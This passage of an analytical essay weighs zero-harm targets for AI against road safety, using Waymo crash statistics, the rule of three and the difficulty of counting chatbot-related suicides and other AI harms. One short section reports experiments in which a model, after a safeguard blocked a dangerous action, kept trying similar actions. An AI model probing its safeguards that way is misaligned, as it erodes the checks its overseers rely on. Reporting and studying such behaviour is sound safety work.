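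Persuasion can also be good for people, as when a chatbot talks someone into seeing a doctor. A designer who reduced a chatbot's influence across the board would lose this benefit. Companies can still set limits without knowing how much influence is safe, as Character.AI did when it ended open-ended conversations for minors. But this is more like closing a road to some people than setting its speed limit, and designers can't calculate whether the restriction is too strict or too lenient.

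Harmful information is a different problem because nobody can take it back. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Their owners could at least clean the machines and change the passwords. If a chatbot explains how to make a dangerous virus, no similar repair is possible, and the user can pass the explanation on. A delay would help only if somebody checked the answer before the user saw it, which is impractical for most conversations. Designers therefore have to rely on the early part of the safety chain, by keeping such knowledge out of the model or stopping the model from sharing it.

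### Attackers and identical copies

Putting up a crash barrier doesn't make a roadside tree move, but attackers look for ways around AI safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes how malicious use of Claude had evolved since its 2025 reports.

Average failure rates are misleading when attackers search for failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in a million wordings of a forbidden request. Almost no ordinary user will use such a wording, but an attacker who tries a million wordings at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts.

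Fixed limits are more reliable than attempts to detect bad intentions. A $500 cap on the refunds an AI agent can issue applies whatever the customer types, though a thief can open a hundred accounts and claim $499 through each. The agent may also test the limits. In a small number of experiments, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a safeguard that blocked dangerous actions. After being blocked, the model often tried something similar until the safeguard blocked it again.

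Road crashes also mostly happen separately, whereas copies of an AI model share their faults and can fail in the same way. In the Anthropic incidents, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites an older kind of example, a faulty update to a widely used security program that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

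A loss limit that is acceptable for one AI system can be unacceptable when many systems share the same fault. Suppose 10,000 shops use refund agents built on the same model, and each shop caps its losses at $20,000. Each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the agents fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and the shops lose a total of $200,000. If they all fail together, the shops lose nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and $200 million on the other. The average loss is the same, but a bank or insurer that could easily cover $200,000 a day might go bankrupt if it had to cover $200 million at once.

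No single shop can fix this by adjusting its own cap. The developer is better placed because it can see failures across many customers and can release a new version to a few of them first. IMDA recommends that companies introduce agents gradually and monitor them during the rollout. A gradual release limits how many copies have a fault when someone first notices it, but it won't help if the fault stays hidden until an outside event triggers it in every copy at once.

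## What do driverless cars show about a zero target for AI?

Harms from driverless cars are easier to count than those from any other AI system. Police record serious crashes, and distance driven is a good measure of exposure. Waymo, which runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, also introduced its cars gradually, starting in Phoenix in 2020 and adding San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

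Its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. They probably kill fewer too, but they haven't driven far enough for anyone to be sure.

### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It bases the estimate on police reports and mileage data for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

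Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and Waymo had three, a reduction of 95%. For crashes with any reported injury, the numbers are about 1,024 and 183, a reduction of 82%. The main types of injury crash were:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
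| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Sweden builds roundabouts because drivers will keep missing red lights. Waymo instead replaces human drivers with software that rarely misses them. This is closer to the older strategy of improving drivers' behaviour, except that software is easier to change than people.

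The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, probably because Waymo can't control the driver behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly came from excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

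In one case, a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash doesn't count under Waymo's method. Police data also leave out human drivers whose vehicles weren't touched, so the comparison between Waymo and human drivers is fair. Under Vision Zero, however, any death in such a crash would count.

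Three serious crashes are so few that chance could have affected the result. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99% for serious crashes and about 79% to 85% for all injury crashes. But the benchmark is inexact because it relies on Waymo's assumption that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

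### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

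Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate. The severity of seven of the 64 crashes was unknown, but even if all seven had injured someone, the injury crash rate would still be about 72% lower.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests this gap may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people report. The study also depends on Waymo's mileage figures and on reports written by the companies, often with parts blacked out. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, and no federal rule requires them to. Outsiders therefore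 can't calculate how often those companies' cars crash per mile.

Several researchers had criticised the comparison before the IIHS study came out. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) cites Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who said Waymos had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both comparisons exclude freeways, which partly answers this objection. But nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so the streets may still not be equivalent.

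Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car to injure. This explains some of the reduction in injuries but probably not most of it, because airbags go off in empty cars too, and crashes that set off an airbag were also down by 82%.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that the record includes help from remote staff, whose role isn't fully public. That matters for judging how well the software drives by itself. But a zero target applies to the harm done by the whole service, so the objection doesn't matter there as long as the service keeps its remote staff as it grows.

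Robotaxis may replace professional drivers more often than average drivers, so professionals could be a better benchmark. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* put Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes at one and a half times that of New York's for-hire drivers. However, Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* reports that the researchers cite discrepancies in the city's data, and Miller (2026) calls the finding wrong, so it is too doubtful to weigh against the other results.

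### Deaths involving Waymos

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. The first died in a seven-car crash in San Francisco in January 2025. NBC Bay Area describes it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, although an Uber test car with a safety driver had killed a pedestrian in 2018. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled. In August 2026, a vehicle hit a man crossing a street in Dallas and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo (FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*).

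If only deaths caused by the software counted, all three deaths would probably be excluded. Vision Zero counts them all, but that doesn't mean Waymo has to make all the safety changes. After the Dallas death, the city might improve safety more by slowing traffic or building a better crossing than Waymo could by updating its software.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it thinks there are too few for a meaningful comparison. When its cars had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, or about one per 64 million miles, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that this was worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. But his comparison mixes deaths with vehicles in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, while both cars have been in a fatal crash. In the IIHS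 data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so Waymo's rate was slightly better than average by that measure.

At the human benchmark rate, drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo seems to have been in two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time. This is encouraging, but it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the benchmark comes from earlier years and fewer cities.

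In January 2026, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* contradicted Zipper's headline. The IIHS study has since strengthened The Argument's case on injuries, but Zipper is still right on deaths alone.

### The rule of three

Even a fleet with no deaths at all would need a long record to show that it was safe. Suppose every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a death, whatever happened on earlier miles. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

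(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if the true rate were higher than 3/n.

The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could still be as high as 3 per 50 million miles, or six fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is almost three times the human rate in the same study.

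In 2025, 36,640 people died on American roads, according to Veronique de Rugy in Reason. If Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, as they did in 2022, there was about one death per 87 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 260 million miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly than that.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million miles. They estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the distance is now a much smaller obstacle.

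But the required distance grows with each fatal crash. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. At the IIHS rate of one fatal crash per 45 million miles, Waymo needed about 285 million miles after its second fatal crash to show that it was safer than human drivers, and it had driven 271 million by June. The Dallas death raised the requirement to about 350 million, which is roughly four more months of driving.

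All this assumes that the cars stay the same. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, since an update can make a car more dangerous. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, collecting 260 million miles would take more than 15 months, so a company that starts again with every major update may never reach that total. But if it never resets the count, its record will partly reflect software it no longer uses. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the long record for deaths and judge each update by more common events, such as injury crashes.

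### How safe should a driverless car be?

Safer than the average driver, as safe as a careful driver, as safe as an airliner, and no deaths at all are four different standards. Applying the rule of three to the national death rate shows how much harder each is to prove:

| Standard | Death rate compared with the average driver | Miles without a death needed to show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than the average driver | The same | 260 million |
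| A careful and competent driver | Half (an assumption) | 520 million |
| Aviation | One twentieth | 5.2 billion |
| No deaths | Zero | No distance is enough |

The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't make a driverless service "safe". The average is still the right benchmark for measuring how road injuries change when Waymos replace ordinary traffic.

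Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. The government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act gives no number, and nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so a regulator can't look up their crash rate. Waymo has used simulations instead. When it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. Simulations can test rare situations safely, but only those somebody has thought to include.

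A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows why this standard also needs judgement. A Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting a child near a primary school at drop-off time. The child reported minor injuries, and the NTSB, the federal crash investigator, opened an investigation. Waymo says a human couldn't have stopped as quickly. But a careful driver might already have been going more slowly, since a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. The car's initial speed of 17 mph (27 km/h) was within the 30 km/h that Vision Zero allows where cars can hit pedestrians, but keeping to a survivable speed doesn't guarantee careful driving.

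Aviation safety is harder to express as a number. The Vision Zero Handbook puts the risk of flying at about a twentieth of the risk of traveling by car, while Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, says flying is up to 1,000 times safer per passenger-mile. The ratio depends heavily on the unit, because an airliner covers far more miles in an hour than a car does. If the standard were a twentieth of the risk by car, Waymo would need about 25 years of driving at its early 2026 pace to prove that it met the standard, even if nobody died.

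A risk limit of zero would keep every car off the road, driverless or not, because no fleet can prove that its death rate is zero. Zero can still guide design as a target. Waymo says it supports Vision Zero and designs its cars to follow the speed limit, but some speed limits are too high to meet that target. About half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 30 mph (48 km/h) or more. Under the Swedish calculation, even cars with automatic braking should go no faster than 40 km/h where they might hit a pedestrian. On such streets, either the city has to lower the limit or separate people from cars, or Waymo has to drive below the limit.

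### Would stricter rules cost lives?

De Rugy argues that opponents of driverless cars, mainly trade unions and trial lawyers, are holding back a technology that could save thousands of lives. The people it saves will never know that it saved them, so they can't lobby for it. She concedes that the counts of serious crashes are small.

Conner, writing for the campaign group Families for Safe Streets, wants regulators to treat driverless cars like aircraft, with independent certification before they carry passengers. The group proposes that the cars be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse in any conditions they are allowed to operate in, such as night or rain. Its long-term goal is for them to be 100 times safer.

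Both sides want fewer deaths, and their disagreement depends largely on whether strict rules make cars safer or only delay them. Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving now at half the usual death rate. They would prevent about 1,830 deaths a year. If regulators made everyone wait three years for cars with a twentieth of the usual rate, about 5,500 people would die who would otherwise have lived. The better cars would then save about 1,650 more people a year than the first ones. That would make up for the deaths during the wait a little over three years after the launch, provided companies would never have made the improvement without the rule. If they would have made it anyway, the delay would save nobody.

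Waymo may be close to the proposed tenfold standard. Its rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes is about a nineteenth of the human rate, with an uncertainty range of roughly a seventh to a ninetieth. But its rate of crashes causing any injury is about a fifth or a sixth of the human rate, so the standard would have to specify which harm it applies to.

The second half of the proposal needs to set a minimum amount of evidence. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there in well under a million miles. A rule that treated this as proof of danger would punish companies for bad luck. Conversely, a company with no crashes in snow may have driven very little in it. Regulators could reasonably let such a company start with a few cars in the new conditions and add more as its record grows.

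Certification would probably matter more for Waymo's competitors than for Waymo. Tesla, for example, redacts most of the important information from its crash reports, including what happened. Requiring every company to publish its mileage and an adequate account of each crash would take very little time, and neither side's argument gives a good reason to oppose it.

Safer cars can also do harm by adding traffic. Zipper expects pleasant, convenient robotaxis to make people travel more by car. Per mile, a Waymo has about 18% of the usual number of injury crashes. If half its miles are empty, it drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, so replacing a private car trip with a Waymo trip still cuts injury crashes by about 64%. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the trip adds risk to the road. A city with a zero target should therefore track total deaths as well as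 the death rate per mile.

### What a good average can hide

Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that lower average harm isn't enough to make driverless cars acceptable. Average harm can fall while risk shifts to other people, or while the cars sometimes drive in ways that would be negligent in a human.

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 10 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 60%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half, and the additional victims may never have used the service. In Waymo's results, by contrast, injury crashes involving pedestrians fell even more than injury crashes overall. The risk could still be higher for a smaller group, such as children or wheelchair users, because the published categories don't separate them.

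Negligent driving is a more immediate concern. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which children may be getting off. In 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles after reports that some had entered closed freeway construction zones. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* replies that human drivers illegally pass school buses by the thousands, and that the important questions are how often the software does it and how quickly the company fixes it.

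Skeptic is right that one such failure doesn't show that driverless cars are worse than people. But a human driver caught passing a school bus can't escape a fine by pointing to a low lifetime crash rate, and it's hard to see why a company should be able to. Under Vision Zero's third rule, the company would have to fix the fault even if its cars passed school buses less often than people do. A recall can also correct thousands of cars at once, which driving lessons can't do for human drivers.

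Koopman expects society to judge robotaxis one incident at a time, whatever the statistics show. Some evidence already supports this. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over. California regulators found that the company had not been fully truthful about the incident. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month, and its owner, General Motors, closed it in December 2024.

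## Why can road deaths be counted when many AI harms cannot?

Researchers were able to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because the police record serious crashes and Waymo publishes its mileage. For most other AI systems, nobody keeps either kind of record. A government could still announce a target of zero harm from them, but it would struggle to tell whether it was getting closer.

### Five conditions for counting a harm

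Road deaths are unusually easy to count, for five reasons.

1. A death is a definite event, which happens to one person at a particular time.
2. Countries largely agree on the definition. The usual international rule counts anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash from injuries received in it.
3. There is an official recorder. The police attend fatal crashes, and a doctor certifies the death.
4. The cause is visible. People may argue about who was at fault, but seldom about whether the crash killed the victim.
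5. There is a measure of exposure, such as the distance people drive, so a country can tell more dangerous roads from busier ones.

The 30-day limit for counting road deaths is arbitrary, since it excludes a victim who dies 31 days after the crash. But a crude rule that every country applies the same way is better for tracking progress than a subtle one that countries interpret differently.

Safety engineers have long concentrated on physical harm for similar reasons. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is tangible and fairly easy to measure, and hardly anyone disputes that it is bad. But engineers risk neglecting harms that are harder to measure, which is a problem even in road safety.

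### What traffic statistics miss

Vision Zero covers serious injuries as well as deaths, and serious injuries are much harder to count. In Britain, any fracture counts as serious. In 2015 the European Union adopted a stricter definition, which requires an injury to reach level 3 on a six-level medical scale. A broken wrist is serious in Britain but usually not under the EU definition. Under Vision Zero, it depends on whether the wrist heals.

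Police and hospital records of injuries also differ. A police officer judges injuries at the roadside, where internal bleeding may not show, while a doctor judges them after an examination. Hospitals treat people the police never hear about, such as a cyclist who slips on ice and breaks a hip. A country's injury count can therefore rise suddenly when it switches from police to hospital records, even if nothing has changed on its roads. Serious injuries typically outnumber deaths by about ten to one, so these less reliable figures cover most of the people in Vision Zero's target.

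Vision Zero's target excludes deaths from exhaust fumes, though they may outnumber deaths in crashes. *On the Alleged Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, a blog post from 2021, gives figures of 5,000 such deaths a year in Sweden and 250 deaths in crashes. It gives no source for these figures, so the ratio of 20 to 1 is only a rough indication. For the United States, it says that pollution from transport kills about twice as many people as crashes do.

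No death certificate can identify exhaust as the cause of one person's heart attack. Scientists instead estimate how much exposure to pollution raises the death rate. If it multiplies the rate by *r*, the number of deaths due to pollution is

deaths from pollution = all deaths × (r − 1) / r

If 10,000 people die in a city each year and pollution raises the death rate by 2%, pollution accounts for about 196 of those deaths (10,000 × 0.02 / 1.02), but nobody can say which ones. This is diffuse harm, meaning harm spread so thinly over many people that it shows up only in statistics.

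Some harms that can't be counted case by case can still be estimated. Scientists can estimate deaths from air pollution, but only because they can measure the air in different places and death registers record how many people died there. Researchers studying AI often lack comparable data on exposure, outcomes, or both.

### Five AI harms

The table compares a road death with five harms in which AI may play a part.

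| Harm | Definite event? | Agreed definition? | Official recorder? | Visible cause? | Measure of exposure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road death | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Distance driven |
| Wrongful arrest after a face match | Yes | Partly | No | Often hidden | Searches, rarely published |
| Biased hiring | Rarely | Partly | No | Only in group figures | Applications, known to employers |
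| Sexual deepfake | Yes | Partly | No | Usually | No good measure |
| Suicide after chatbot use | Yes | Yes, for the death | Yes, for the death | No | Users, known to companies |
| Loss of skill or emotional dependence | No | No | No | No | Hours of use, known to companies |

The most common problem is that nobody is officially responsible for recording the harm, and recent laws do little to solve it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's reporting rules as narrow and notes that nobody has to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few developers and only extreme events, such as catastrophic harm or losing control of a model. Neither would produce a record comparable to a national register of road deaths.

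Wrongful arrests are the easiest of the five to count. Police already record arrests, so they could also record whether a face match led to each one. At present, the suspect may never find out that one did. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2026 page by the American Civil Liberties Union that counts "more than a dozen" wrongful arrests from face matches in the United States. Nobody can tell how dangerous the practice is without also knowing the number of searches. A dozen wrongful arrests in 10,000 searches would be an alarming rate of about one in 800, but in 10 million searches the rate would be about one in 800,000.

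Officials would also have to define "wrongful". Someone who spends a night in a cell because the software picked out the wrong face has clearly been harmed. It is less clear whether to count an arrest in which a witness also identified the wrong person.

Victims of biased hiring usually can't tell that anything has happened to them. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a screening tool passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women. If it had treated the women like the men, another 100 women would have passed, but nobody can say which of the 800 rejected women they were. The employer can see the gap by comparing the two groups' pass rates, and an auditor can test for bias by submitting identical applications under men's and women's names. Either method can show that a tool is biased without identifying any of the victims.

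Sexual deepfakes do have identifiable victims, but there are too many images to record one at a time. Booth (2026), a journalist at TIME, cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which would be about 160,000 a day. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm from AI, added 12 entries on synthetic sexual images in the three months to July 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since an entry can cover many images and a "sexualised" image may not be illegal, but the database can't show how common the practice is.

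There is no good measure of exposure for deepfakes either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated it from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a website for sharing code. This misses teenagers who make deepfakes with a phone app and don't use GitHub. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms this common. A survey could ask a random sample of people whether anyone has made a sexual deepfake of them, though some victims won't know.

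Loss of skill and emotional dependence meet only one of the conditions for counting harm, measurable exposure, and only companies can measure that exposure properly. A student who loses the ability to write an essay does not lose it on a particular day. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that slow harms such as dependency "rarely produce a discrete reportable event", so its method probably undercounts them. It also relies entirely on accounts by journalists, lawyers, regulators and platforms, with none from the children themselves.

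Researchers could still measure these harms. They could test students' writing without AI, give half of them a chatbot for a year and then test everyone again. The result would be an average difference in marks rather than a number of victims. Zero is a doubtful target for that difference, because people have always let some skills go when a tool made them unnecessary. Someone would first have to decide how much loss is serious, and for which skills. Fearnley and colleagues want safety engineers to cover psychological harm, which they think existing methods could handle with some changes. They would leave out wider harms to society, such as the erosion of democratic norms, because those methods can't handle them.

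### The suicides that no total would reveal

Suicide after chatbot use differs from the other four because the death itself is about as easy to count as a road death. The difficulty is attribution, which means establishing that a particular system caused or contributed to a particular harm.

Suppose a billion people use chatbots. This is a realistic number, since ChatGPT alone had around 850 million weekly users in December 2025, according to the figures Mengesha and colleagues used. The World Health Organization estimates that around 720,000 people a year die by suicide. In a world of about eight billion people, this is 9 per 100,000. If chatbot users died at the same rate, the number of suicides among them each year would be

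1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000

even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. A 1% change in either direction would be 900 deaths, more than four times the number of people who died on Swedish roads in 2025.

A change of this size would be hard to detect because nobody knows how many suicides to expect among chatbot users. Random variation would not hide it, since that is typically only about 300 in a total of 90,000. But users differ from the world's population. About 18% of ChatGPT's users live in the United States, where the suicide rate is around 14 per 100,000, and the youngest children, who hardly ever die by suicide, rarely use it. If the true rate without chatbots were 8 per 100,000 instead of 9, the expected total would fall by 10,000, which is 11 times the change being looked for. The world's suicide rate also fell by roughly 2% a year between 2000 and 2021, mostly before chatbots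 could have had any influence. And death registers don't show who used a chatbot, so nobody has an actual count of suicides among users.

The total number of suicides would also show only the net effect of chatbots. If chatbots contributed to 3,000 suicides a year and prevented 3,000 others, the total would not change. Lawsuits against chatbot companies can reveal some of the suicides that chatbots contributed to, but not those they prevented, because people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue.

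### What OpenAI's figures add

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people. In an average week, about 1,700 of the billion would die by suicide. Even if all 1,700 had such a conversation that week, they would be only about one in 870 of the people who did.

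Counting these conversations therefore measures exposure better than harm. It shows how many people a chatbot could help or hurt, but even this number is uncertain. If OpenAI's detection method wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users, about a third of the 1.5 million would be false alarms. The method would also miss people who don't state their intentions. OpenAI warns that because such events are rare, small differences in how they are measured can greatly change the reported number.

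Mengesha and colleagues used the figures to estimate whether chatbots were becoming safer in the United States. They counted conversations in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and then estimated how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
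| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the share of harmful responses fell by almost half, while their number rose by about two-thirds. Both figures matter for a zero target, because an official who looked only at the share would see rapid progress even though more people were getting bad responses.

The estimate rests on large assumptions. It applies OpenAI's 0.15% to every month of both years and to every company's chatbots, so the threefold rise in conversations reflects only growth in users. The share of harmful responses comes from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations, and chatbots probably do better in easier ones. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they estimated only a 59% chance that use was rising while the rate of harm fell, a 10% chance that both were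 rising, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive.

Above all, figures on bad responses can show whether a chatbot is behaving better, but not how many people live or die as a result.

### Studies that could detect an effect

The most convincing study would be a randomised trial. A company that had developed a new safeguard could introduce it for a random half of its users first, and then compare suicides in the two halves. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of deaths the trial would need is roughly

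D = 31.4 / (ln R)²

where *D* is the total number of suicides in both groups and *R* is the suicide rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it. At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, the trial would need to be about this large:

| Reduction in suicides | Deaths needed | Users to follow for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 310,000 | 3.5 billion |
| 10% | 2,800 | 33 million |
| 50% | 65 | 1 million |

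A trial could detect a 10% effect on suicides but not a 1% effect, which would require several times as many users as ChatGPT has. Detecting a 10% effect would take far fewer users if the company included only those who had shown signs of suicidal intent. If 200 in 100,000 of them died by suicide each year, about 1.5 million users would be enough.

But companies generally don't know which of their users have died. To find out, they would have to match accounts to death registers, which would require users' consent or a law allowing it, and strict protection for very private data. A trial could be smaller if it counted hospital visits for self-harm, which are more common than suicides, but it would face the same privacy problem. It would also be wrong for a company to withhold a safeguard it already had good reason to think would save lives. A trial is easier to defend when a company has to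 introduce a safeguard gradually anyway, or doesn't know which of two versions works better.

Researchers outside the companies could compare people who died by suicide with similar people who didn't. Suppose 30% of those who died had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 10% of the others. The whole difference could exist even if chatbots were harmless, because people in despair may be more likely both to seek support and to die by suicide. Matching people by age, diagnosis and earlier suicide attempts would reduce this problem but not remove it.

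Researchers can also study sudden changes in access. When Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for under-18s in November 2025, they could in principle have compared 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after, much as Dragan compared New York with its suburbs. The number of deaths may be too small to show an effect, though. If five million minors lost access and 6 in 100,000 of them would normally die by suicide each year, that is 300 deaths. A 10% fall would be 30 fewer, while chance alone typically moves such a total by about 17 from one year to the next. Some of the teenagers would also switch to another chatbot.

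None of these studies could establish what caused a particular death. Suicide is hard to predict even for people in obvious danger. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Even investigators who have read a dead user's conversations can't know whether that person would have been among the three or four without the chatbot.

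### How incident databases collect cases

Without official records, researchers mostly rely on two public collections of news reports. The AI Incident Database began in November 2020 as a nonprofit project. Members of the public can submit press reports, and editors group those about the same event under one number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the entries added from May to July 2026, ending with Incident 1618.

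The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a more automated system, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and merge reports that seem to describe the same event. An incident involves actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the system finds about 30 incidents and hazards a day and probably captures only some of those that happen.

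At the start of December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,500 incidents and hazards, 12 times as many entries as the AI Incident Database had in July. The hazards explain part of the gap. Entries for 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse, a credit-rating agency's stress test that led to no downgrades, and a plan to put a data centre in space. Nobody had yet been harmed in these cases. The same day's entries also include an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations.

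Duplicates inflate the total too. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit over one death can stay in the news for years. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three individual cases remained.

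The AI Incident Database has the opposite problem, because a single entry can cover many harms. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, notes that some entries combine many related cases into one story. In the May to July batch, one incident is Discord's moderation system reportedly banning more than 8,000 people by mistake, and another is a system reportedly mispronouncing or skipping graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona. In the same study of self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries for 2025 in this database and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all from two entries.

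Both collections also depend on what journalists choose to cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. It found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any company that files reports with the US financial regulator, except Google's owner, Alphabet. Far more people use OpenAI's systems than a smaller company's, and far more journalists write about them, so the higher count doesn't show that they are more dangerous.

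### Why a rising count need not mean rising harm

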